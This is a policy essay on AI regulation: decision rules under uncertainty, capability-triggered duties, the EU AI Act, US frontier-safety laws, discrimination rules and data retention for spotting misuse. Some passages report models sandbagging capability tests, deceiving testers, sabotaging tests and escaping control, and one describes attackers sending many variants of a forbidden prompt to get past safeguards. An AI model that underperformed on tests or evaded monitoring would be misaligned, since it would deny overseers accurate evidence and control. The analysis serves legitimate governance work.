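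**The precautionary principle**, in its strictest form, forbids an activity that might be dangerous until someone proves it safe. The developer could not prove that here, because the tests miss a fifth of dangerous models. Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, so a regulator that applied the principle consistently would have to forbid every step, including doing nothing. If scientists could use the model to design a vaccine, banning it might also lead to deaths. Milder versions of the principle avoid this problem. Winter and Bullock note that the European Union's version weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating, which makes it a form of cost-benefit analysis.

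**Maximin** means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Publishing and testing could both end in a pandemic, so the regulator bans the model. It would ban the model even if the tests caught 99.9% of dangerous models, because maximin doesn't take into account how likely the worst outcome is.

Sunstein traces the usual defence of maximin to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought it worked best when the chooser could not assign probabilities, cared little about gains above what the safe option guaranteed, and would find the worst outcome of the other options unacceptable. The second condition rarely holds for AI, because a government that eliminated the worst cases would also give up large gains in health and income. In Sunstein's example, a regulator following maximin would ban a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, lose $10 million.

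Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that maximin suits AI and that regulators need not wait for precise probabilities. He is right that they need not wait, but his evidence is a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. A regulator that believed this figure would not need maximin, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify strong measures. If it did not believe the figure, it would have less reason to think the danger was serious enough for maximin.

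Maximin is also a poor way to set a budget. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and just as many lesser hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. A society that follows maximin may spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for harms that are almost certain. For an AI regulator, this would mean moving every auditor to model testing, even if the last one moved added very little.

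In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the maximin rule generally a "terrible idea" for regulation, though attractive under some conditions. He has since become more open to it. He thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and caution does not require giving up too much. If the danger is catastrophic and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable even when regulators cannot assign probabilities.

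**Keeping options open** means avoiding irreversible decisions while there is still something to learn. The regulator in the example would hold the release and test the model, because it can lift a hold but cannot recall published weights. Winter and Bullock apply the idea to governments. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building expertise, legal powers and access to information.

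This approach can also justify doing very little. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argues for holding back rules on AI because waiting can provide valuable information. This argument has some merit because laws can also be hard to undo. Winter and Bullock mention a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made largely obsolete. But an obsolete law is still easier to reverse than a pandemic, because Congress can repeal it.

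Waiting also makes sense only if the regulator learns something from it. If the tests in the example caught only 10% of dangerous models, holding the model for testing would not be the best choice, however likely the model was to be dangerous. The regulator should then publish or ban the model at once, or spend the money on better tests.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues built the *International AI Safety Report 2026* around the difficulty of timing these decisions. AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their effects on society takes much longer to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. This problem is most severe for new risks from AI's most advanced abilities, so the 2026 report concentrates on those and omits subjects the 2025 edition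 covered, such as bias and privacy.

The dilemma has two main causes. Researchers cannot reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer or predict what a new one will be able to do, and developers know things outsiders do not, such as which data they used and what went wrong during training. Scientific understanding may eventually improve if regulators wait, but waiting will not make a company publish its test results. A regulator can therefore get evidence sooner by requiring disclosure. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have all begun measures to produce evidence faster.

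A regulator could have good evidence of a danger and still lack the power to act on it because, as Bengio and colleagues note, major laws usually take years to pass.

Some rules can go out of date even when lawmakers understood the technology. Several governments give AI models extra scrutiny if training them took more than a set amount of computing. Developers can now improve a model by using more computing each time it answers, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than lawmakers expected. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper published by George Washington University, recommends scheduled reviews as the normal way to regulate new technologies, but treats extreme risks separately. This is sensible, because a review five years after a law takes effect can correct a badly designed audit but would come too late to stop a pandemic.

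### Rules with triggers

A government can also pass a rule now that takes effect only if a danger appears. Such a rule names a capability, a test for it and the duties that apply if a model has it. Companies call their own versions if-then commitments. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon, the developer must protect the model's weights better, control who uses it and monitor that use. The June 2026 executive order also used a trigger, but its test for cyber capabilities was secret and the duties were voluntary.

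People who expect dangerous models next year and people who expect them in 30 years can both accept a trigger, a rule under which duties begin only when a model reaches a stated level of capability. Developers of weaker models bear little cost in the meantime, but the regulator has to pay for testing before any model reaches that level.

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing serious risks, and many of their promises were to act if a model reached a set level of risk. Under Meta's framework at the time, the company would not release a model that reached its "high" risk level and would stop developing one that reached "critical". Most frameworks covered weapons, cyberattacks and highly autonomous AI. Only a few covered present harms, such as unlawful discrimination, which the chipmaker Nvidia included. Leaving out present harms is partly reasonable, since a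 government does not need to wait for a trigger before acting on a harm that is already happening.

The main weakness of tying duties to a capability test is that the test can be wrong. Suppose a rule applies to models that solve at least half of a set of laboratory problems. A model able to solve 70% might recognise the test, solve only 40% and avoid the duties. Bengio and colleagues report that models have deliberately underperformed in experiments, which researchers call sandbagging. A test can also overstate a model's ability. A model can score well on multiple-choice questions by finding shortcuts, without having the ability being tested, so a harmless model could trigger costly duties.

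A trigger may also change how developers test their models. A company that would lose months of sales if its model set off the trigger has a reason to choose a test that is unlikely to do so, or to stop testing once it gets a reassuring result. Bengio and colleagues found no standard external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks, and no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

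Regulators can reduce these problems without abandoning triggers. They can set the test threshold below the level that worries them, as Google does with early-warning tests, and have outsiders run the tests. They can also apply the duties unless the developer shows that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and several companies did something similar when they added safeguards to new models in 2025. Reversing the burden of proof catches more dangerous models but also imposes duties on more harmless ones, so it makes most sense for abilities that could cause irreversible harm. A serious incident after release should also trigger the duties, regardless of the model's earlier test scores.

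### Urgency and consequence

Different harms also need different kinds of work. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) sorts harms by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how often a harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how little time there is to intervene. Consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

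| | Limited, correctable consequences | Wide consequences, often hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | **Rapid response:** share warnings between platforms, stop similar cases and help victims | **Safeguards before deployment:** test for dangerous abilities, restrict or postpone use and prepare to shut the system down |
| **Less urgent** | **Routine management:** review quality, collect complaints and check periodically | **Long-term monitoring:** track effects on different groups and adjust how people use AI |

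Fraud with cloned voices belongs under rapid response. The FBI has recorded campaigns since April 2025 in which criminals used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials and seek access to accounts, information or money. The method is easy to repeat, but each fraud usually harms a limited number of people. A regulator can do the most good by spotting new campaigns quickly and warning likely targets.

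Loss of control over AI probably belongs under safeguards before deployment, where the World Internet Conference puts advances that could lead to superintelligence. It can be urgent even though it has not happened at the scale people fear, because there might be very little time to intervene once it began. Someone who expects AI to advance slowly and give plenty of warning could reasonably choose long-term monitoring instead.

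The grid gives people who fear catastrophe and people who doubt it more specific questions to argue about, such as how much warning there would be and what evidence would move a harm to another box. It does not settle their dispute. It sets no numerical thresholds, and its measure of urgency combines harm that is already frequent with harm that would leave little time to react. The World Internet Conference expects harms to move between boxes as AI spreads and safeguards improve, and recommends regular reviews.

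A harm's place on the grid also does not determine how many staff it should get. If an agency's testers are idle because no developer has given them a model to test, the agency could be right to assign its next inspector to the fraud team, even if it agrees that loss of control needs safeguards before deployment.

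## Which harms have lawmakers put first?

By December 2026, lawmakers in Europe and the United States had acted most firmly against sexual deepfakes and chatbots that endanger children. They had also begun requiring the largest AI developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes. But the European Union had postponed its broad duties to prevent discrimination, and Colorado had repealed its own before they took effect.

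| Law | Harm addressed | Main duty | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Discrimination and unsafe decisions in areas such as hiring and credit | Manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| **EU AI Act, systemic-risk models** | Severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force |
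| **EU AI Act, new bans** | Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | Do not supply AI systems that make them | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| **Colorado AI Act (2024)** | Discrimination in important decisions | Take reasonable care to prevent it | Repealed before it took effect |
| **Colorado SB 26-189** | Unfair automated decisions | Give notice, an explanation and human review | Starts 1 January 2027 |
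| **California SB 53** | Catastrophes caused by frontier models | Publish safety plans and report incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | The same | The same, with faster incident reports | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| **Illinois AI Safety Measures Act** | The same | Similar, plus a yearly outside audit | Starts 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| **California SB 243** | Chatbots that harm children or suicidal users | Remind children to take breaks and respond to talk of suicide | In force since 1 January 2026 |
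| **FRONTIER Act (US Congress)** | Catastrophes caused by frontier models | Transparency reports and audits | Bill in the House |

### Two regimes in the EU's AI Act

The rules for high-risk systems depend on what people use AI for. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage its risks, check the data behind it, document how it works and let a person oversee it, however simple the software is. The rules for systemic-risk models depend on the model itself, and the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer then has safety duties regardless of how customers use the model. If a bank builds a loan-scoring tool on a frontier model, the high-risk rules can apply to the tool and the systemic-risk rules to the model.

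In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit and policing, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys will apply from 2 August 2028. The schedule for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

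Some systems may never have to meet the high-risk rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules will cover a system already on the market in December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it later. A company could start selling hiring software in November 2027 and leave it largely unchanged without ever having to comply. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay extends it to another 16 months of new products. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

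To find out whether software treats ethnic groups differently, a company usually needs data on people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The Omnibus lets more companies use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, but does not require them to check for it.

The two new bans cover AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. According to Orrick, the bans apply to apps designed for the purpose, and can also apply to a general chatbot if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Grok probably fit that description in early January 2026.

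The EU's AI Office would supervise a chatbot like Grok, because the Omnibus gave it sole charge of AI systems built into very large online platforms. The office can inspect companies and impose recurring penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a violation continues.

### Colorado drops the duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. Developers of this software and the businesses using it would have had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Businesses would also have had to assess the software's effects and run a risk-management programme. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists these among the duties the legislature removed in May 2026. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is a campaign group that had supported the original Act.

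Under the replacement, SB 26-189, a business must tell people before it uses automated technology that will materially influence such a decision. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain the technology's role and offer a meaningful review by a person. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the state's existing anti-discrimination laws apply to these decisions and that only the attorney general can enforce the new law.

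Suppose a lender's software rejects 30% of qualified applicants from one ethnic group and 15% from another. Under the 2024 Act, the lender would have had to look for that gap. Under the new law, each rejected applicant can ask for an explanation and a review, but cannot see how the software treated other applicants. A reviewer may correct a few decisions while the pattern continues. Someone who can examine all the applications, such as the attorney general, would have to find the pattern.

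The new law is still broader than its closest equivalent, California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which start on the same day. Those regulations apply only when technology substantially replaces human judgement. Unlike Colorado's law, they do not cover insurance or public benefits. Some states have also kept direct bans on AI discrimination in particular fields. For example, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups.

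### Frontier laws in three states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights from theft.

Both laws set a low threshold for catastrophe. National Law Review reports that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A large chemical explosion could do that much harm. The financial threshold is a hundredth of the one in Saeri and colleagues' survey, so the state laws cover far smaller disasters than those in most arguments about existential risk.

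Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials check the disclosures. This should help legislators write better rules later, but only if the reports cover the incidents that matter. They did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents, which fell outside SB 53, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake.

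New York's definitions, which the law firm Wiley sets out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), suggest how such a gap can arise. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody might therefore not count. Regulators most need to hear about near misses like this, because they may show a danger while there is still time to reduce it.

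New York is stricter in other ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. If lives are in immediate danger, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a separate state office had opened registration for developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is at most 0.6% of a large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter these companies more than the fines.

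In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require independent audits. Developers must pay an outside auditor to review their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), starting in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). State lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer is unlikely to run one safety programme for those states and a weaker one for the rest of the country, so the three laws may work much like a national standard.

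The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that a developer largely sets its own standard. New York can penalise a company that breaks its own published framework, but this does little to constrain a company whose framework promises little.

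### Children and chatbots

California also has the best-known law on children's use of chatbots. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. If an operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for responding when any user talks about suicide, and take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from showing sexual images to children.

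Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, one of a batch of AI bills described in Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). He vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots if harm was foreseeable. But SB 243 gives injured people the right to sue, which Colorado's and New York's laws do not. A family can seek at least $1,000 for each violation without waiting for the attorney general to act.

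### Washington's choices

Congress has passed one important law on harm from AI-generated content, the Take It Down Act of 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Federal measures on frontier models, such as the June 2026 executive order and the White House Accord, remain voluntary.

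The Trump administration has tried to take several social harms off the federal agenda. In its July 2025 plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. It did not ask NIST to remove references to harmful bias, which the guide treats separately. The guide is voluntary, so the change would not make any discrimination legal, but many companies use the guide to decide which risks to check for. In the same plan, the administration supported research on controlling AI systems and testing them for national security risks.

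The White House's March 2026 legislative framework puts children first. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists the framework's seven areas, beginning with parental controls, age checks and safeguards against sexual exploitation and self-harm. The White House asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to keep general state laws that protect children and consumers. It also says states should not regulate AI development, a restriction that would threaten laws like SB 53.

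In June, two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of a much longer law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) proposes outside audits of frontier developers, whistleblower protections and a permanent legal basis for CAISI, the federal testing centre. Its threshold for catastrophe matches California's, but its definition of a safety incident is wider. Any loss of control over a frontier model would count, even if no one was hurt, so the OpenAI hack would probably have qualified.

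The draft also contains a form of cost-benefit analysis. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An auditor would have to judge this for each developer, using the probabilities that experts dispute most.

Of the 46 sections in the draft federal AI bill, 21 concern the workforce, with provisions for better statistics on job losses and more training. None is specifically about discrimination in hiring or lending. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

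In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave in place rules for businesses that use AI and protections for minors, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The leading attempt in Congress to override the states therefore targets laws on catastrophic harm more than laws on discrimination or children.

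The president and his agencies have concentrated on challenging laws against AI discrimination, such as Colorado's. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

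A compromise may be possible in the Democratic-led House that meets in January 2027. In November, Trahan called for the FRONTIER Act to set a minimum, so that stricter state laws would stay in force. New York could then keep its 72-hour deadline even if the federal one were longer. Congress would still have to decide who judges whether a state law is stricter overall if it is tougher on one point and weaker on another.

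### Britain, India and Africa

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute, which is the country's best-equipped public laboratory for studying AI, would concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would set up a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The change did not alter anyone's legal rights, because the institute has no regulatory powers. An employer whose software discriminates can still break Britain's Equality Act.

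India shifted the emphasis when it hosted the fourth summit in the Bletchley series, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Only one of the seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, while others dealt with skills, inclusion, science and economic growth. At Bletchley, existential risk had dominated the round tables on risk. In the same month as its summit, the Indian government also adopted binding rules against a familiar harm, requiring social media platforms to label AI-generated images, video and audio.

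Many African governments prioritise gaining the benefits of AI. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines the national AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and other public statements. Every strategy strongly emphasised economic development. Attention to safety varied much more, and the paper rates it high in Morocco and Nigeria but low in six countries, including Egypt and Senegal.

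When African governments discussed safety, they mostly meant misinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little discussion of what they call structural risks, such as concentrated power and advanced systems with harmful goals. They suggest one practical reason is that familiar harms have identifiable victims and fit the laws countries already have. Scarce money and staff also matter. Still, the researchers reject the idea that safety is a luxury for later, because harms such as election misinformation have already reached the continent.

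The study's conclusion that governments ignore structural risks is too strong. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms, which seem to fit the study's definition of structural risk. Speeches can also differ from detailed plans. Ethiopia's public statements rated low on safety, but its written strategy rated medium to high. Neither shows how a government spends its money. The study does show that discrimination versus extinction is not the main debate everywhere. A health ministry with few doctors may worry more about whether it can get useful AI at all than about either risk.

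### Did discrimination rules really retreat?

Present harms such as discrimination lost priority in the EU and in American federal policy in 2025 and 2026, but not everywhere and not completely. The EU postponed its high-risk rules but kept their substance. Colorado's reversal went furthest, because it replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with rights for people who have already received a bad decision. Older anti-discrimination laws still cover decisions made with AI, and the Illinois employment rule and New York City's audit law remain.

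Rules on catastrophic harm also advanced over the same period, but they mostly require disclosure. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Colorado's original Act had also required reasonable care, in its case to prevent discrimination, which is a present harm. Both states ended up requiring disclosure instead. The EU, by contrast, requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce serious risks as well as describe them.

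Lawmakers were most willing to ban things outright when the harm was sexual or involved children. These are present harms with identifiable victims, so lawmakers have not simply put future risks ahead of present ones.

### Why some rules advanced and others stalled

The European Union delayed its high-risk rules partly because technical standards were missing, according to Orrick. A company can show that it meets the rules by following official standards. Without them, it has to work out for itself what a phrase such as "human oversight" requires. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) describes the new dates as fixed, so companies could still have to interpret the rules themselves if the standards are late.

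A lack of official standards does not explain why the duties on general-purpose models survived, because developers of those models had no official standards either. The EU gave them a code of practice to follow instead. It also does not explain Colorado's repeal, because the state's original Act referred companies to NIST's guide, which had been available since 2023.

**Compliance cost** fits more of the cases, because a law that creates work for thousands of firms is likely to meet more resistance than one that affects a handful. SB 53 mainly burdens a small number of very large companies, while Colorado's Act would have affected employers, lenders, insurers, landlords and hospitals across the state. The EU's high-risk rules also reach far more businesses than its rules for systemic-risk models.

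Concern about the burden also narrowed New York's RAISE Act, which addresses catastrophic harms. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then brought the act closer to California's law. However, cost alone cannot explain why Colorado gave up its duty of care, because the state could have kept the duty for large companies only, much as California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for large developers.

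Lobbying affected both kinds of law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that pressure from the technology industry weakened SB 53's safety and liability provisions. Lobbying may therefore explain why so many laws require disclosure. It does not explain well why lawmakers treated discrimination and catastrophe differently, unless the industry fought harder against rules on discrimination, which a comparison of two states' laws cannot establish.

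**Litigation** came too late to be the main reason Colorado replaced its AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the Act violated free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. The legislature replaced the Act a few weeks later, before any court ruled. But Governor Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the Act in 2024, and legislators had tried twice to amend it in 2025. The lawsuit probably made it easier to finish a retreat that had already begun. It may also discourage other states from imposing similar duties. An equal-protection claim is a natural way to challenge a law on discrimination but has no obvious use against a law on engineered pathogens.

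None of these explanations accounts well for the changes at Britain's institute or the plan for NIST's guide. Neither body was imposing a duty on companies, so there was no compliance deadline to postpone and no new legal burden to challenge in court. Both governments chose to give some social harms less official attention, which is more direct evidence of their priorities than a delayed deadline.

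## Which rules serve both aims, and where do the aims conflict?

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that rules against present harms make it easier to regulate more dangerous systems later, because legislators can amend an existing law faster than they can write a new one. Fear of catastrophe can also win support for regulation from people who care little about privacy or discrimination. Governments that cut back official work on bias while expanding work on security seem to assume instead that one comes at the expense of the other.

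Brauner and Chan add that present and future harms share causes. Developers do not know how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended, and competition rewards them for releasing systems before checking them properly. One of their examples is software that was meant to allocate health care by need but used past spending to measure it. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software underestimated how ill they were. An advanced system pursuing the wrong goal would be a larger failure of the same kind.

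Problems with the same cause can need different remedies. Engineers can fix the health software by giving it a better measure of illness, but nobody knows how to make an equivalent repair to a model that deceives its testers. Brauner and Chan accept that work on the two problems sometimes differs. The false-choice argument is convincing about political support and the broad kinds of law a country needs, but whether a single rule can serve both aims depends on its details.

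### Four measures and two kinds of system

A paper from a California State Assembly committee separates automated decision systems, fairly simple tools that use past data to make predictions for a narrow purpose, from frontier models, which have different purposes and fail in different ways. Four popular measures could apply to both:

| Measure | Biased hiring tool | Dangerous frontier model |
|---|---|---|
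| **Incident reporting** | The maker reports how often the tool selects each group | The developer reports that a model has broken into an outside system |
| **Outside audits** | An auditor looks for unfair gaps in employers' records | An auditor tests dangerous abilities and tries to defeat the safeguards |
| **Whistleblower protection** | An engineer reveals that managers ignored a failed bias test | A researcher reveals that managers ignored signs of sabotage |
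| **Liability** | Rejected applicants sue for lost wages | Victims of an attack sue for the damage |

Incident reporting is hard to design for both aims because a break-in happens on a particular day, while bias emerges over many decisions. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45% of women. An analyst would need records of about 1,600 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that gap from luck. No single rejection is an incident, so a 72-hour deadline would have no obvious starting point, and regular reports of selection rates would work better. But after a break-in, officials may need to warn other targets within hours.

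The reports also need different readers. Job applicants benefit if anyone can see the selection rates, but publishing a full account of a break-in could teach others how to repeat it. A legislature could put both reporting duties in one law, with separate definitions and deadlines, but it would have to make both kinds of report compulsory. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said after the 2026 containment failures that voluntary reports from AI companies had proved insufficient.

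Bias auditors can measure the gap in selection rates, but auditors of frontier models have no comparable number for the danger of losing control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a researcher at the testing organisation METR, warns that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" goes beyond what the science supports. She points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Even a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on the test.

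A law that requires every auditor to issue a certificate would therefore suit hiring tools better than frontier models. For now, frontier auditors would do more good by publishing what they tested and what they could not rule out. A certificate can also mislead employers, because a tool can select men and women at equal rates and still be useless at finding good workers.

Whistleblower protection is probably the easiest of the four to share, because it does not require anyone to decide in advance which harm is worse. A law protecting people who report lawbreaking covers the engineer at the hiring-software company, because discrimination is already illegal. It may not cover a researcher who finds that a model sabotages its tests, which may be a serious danger without being a crime. California's SB 53 addresses this gap by protecting certain staff who report a substantial danger of catastrophe,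 but that protection does not cover the engineer's report. The researcher's evidence might also include instructions for a weapon, so the official who receives it needs secure storage and the expertise to judge it.

Tokson and colleagues expect liability lawsuits to encourage careful testing. A rejected job applicant's main obstacle is finding out what the software did, so access to evidence would help more than larger damages. If a frontier model causes harm, the losses may exceed the developer's assets, and a victim may struggle to prove that the developer was careless because nobody fully understands the system.

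The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, proposed different liability standards for specialized and general-purpose AI. AI built for one field would follow the legal standards of that field. Developers of advanced general-purpose systems would have to prove that they had not been negligent, and developers of the most capable ones would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful. For harm caused by these most capable systems, a victim could collect the full sum from any company held liable. If a small firm's agent damaged a hospital and the firm then went bankrupt, the hospital could collect from the developer, provided a court held both companies liable.

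Strict liability would make little sense for hiring software, because the software is meant to reject most applicants and a court would still have to decide which rejections were unfair. The institute's proposal is a sensible way to cover both systems in one statute, but it gives them separate rules.

### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) called the division between researchers focused on near-term concerns and those focused on long-term ones a mistake. Work on making today's systems explainable and robust may help with more powerful ones, and the rules and habits that governments adopt early may shape what they can do later. On this view, researchers who work on one kind of harm should ask what their work implies for the other.

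In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that people worried about near-term harms and people worried about long-term harms cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own reasons. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. For example, a judge who believes in natural rights and one who cares only about consequences can both uphold free speech without settling which of them is right about morality.

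Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity both supported the September 2026 letter asking Trump to publish the frontier framework, though they would probably disagree about what the framework should contain.

The objection is that coalition members' different reasons for supporting a rule matter again once a government has to settle a budget or a definition. Suppose a coalition wins $5 million a year for "independent AI audits". If auditing a hiring tool costs $50,000 and auditing a frontier model costs $1 million, the money could pay for 100 hiring-tool audits, five frontier-model audits or a mix of the two. Members who joined to fight discrimination will want a different mix from those who joined to prevent pandemics, and their agreement to support audits doesn't settle which to choose.

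Definitions cause the same trouble. The coalition might support "incident reporting" unanimously and then split over whether a gap in selection rates is an incident. Such agreements still have value, since many laws pass with the support of people who want them for different reasons, but these disputes are a reason to bargain over the details early. A coalition could, for example, agree on separate budgets for the two kinds of audit before it starts campaigning.

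### Keeping users' data to catch misuse

The two aims conflict more directly over privacy. On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days on every platform that offered them. The change affected organisations that had arranged for zero data retention, under which Anthropic stored nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that nothing changed for people with consumer accounts, whose conversations the company already kept.

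Anthropic wanted the data because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. An attacker can send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A monitoring system can't detect this pattern unless it retains requests after they are answered. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless until someone examines many requests together.

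Anthropic limited what its staff could do with the data. A small group of approved reviewers could read a conversation only if software had flagged it for potentially serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. They could not copy the conversation or alter the log that recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping it. These precautions are serious, but they don't help a law firm that has promised its clients no supplier will store their files.

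Business customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, and Anthropic changed it within three months. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system, designed with more than 100 customers, that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. A public beta opened in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). The system flags possible misuse for the customer's staff to investigate (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

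This arrangement eases the conflict when a criminal has stolen an employee's login, because the customer wants to catch the intruder as much as Anthropic does. It works much less well if the customer is the attacker, because a front company for a hacking group would receive the alerts about its own conduct and have every reason to ignore them. Vetting customers before they join would therefore matter more than it did under the June rule.

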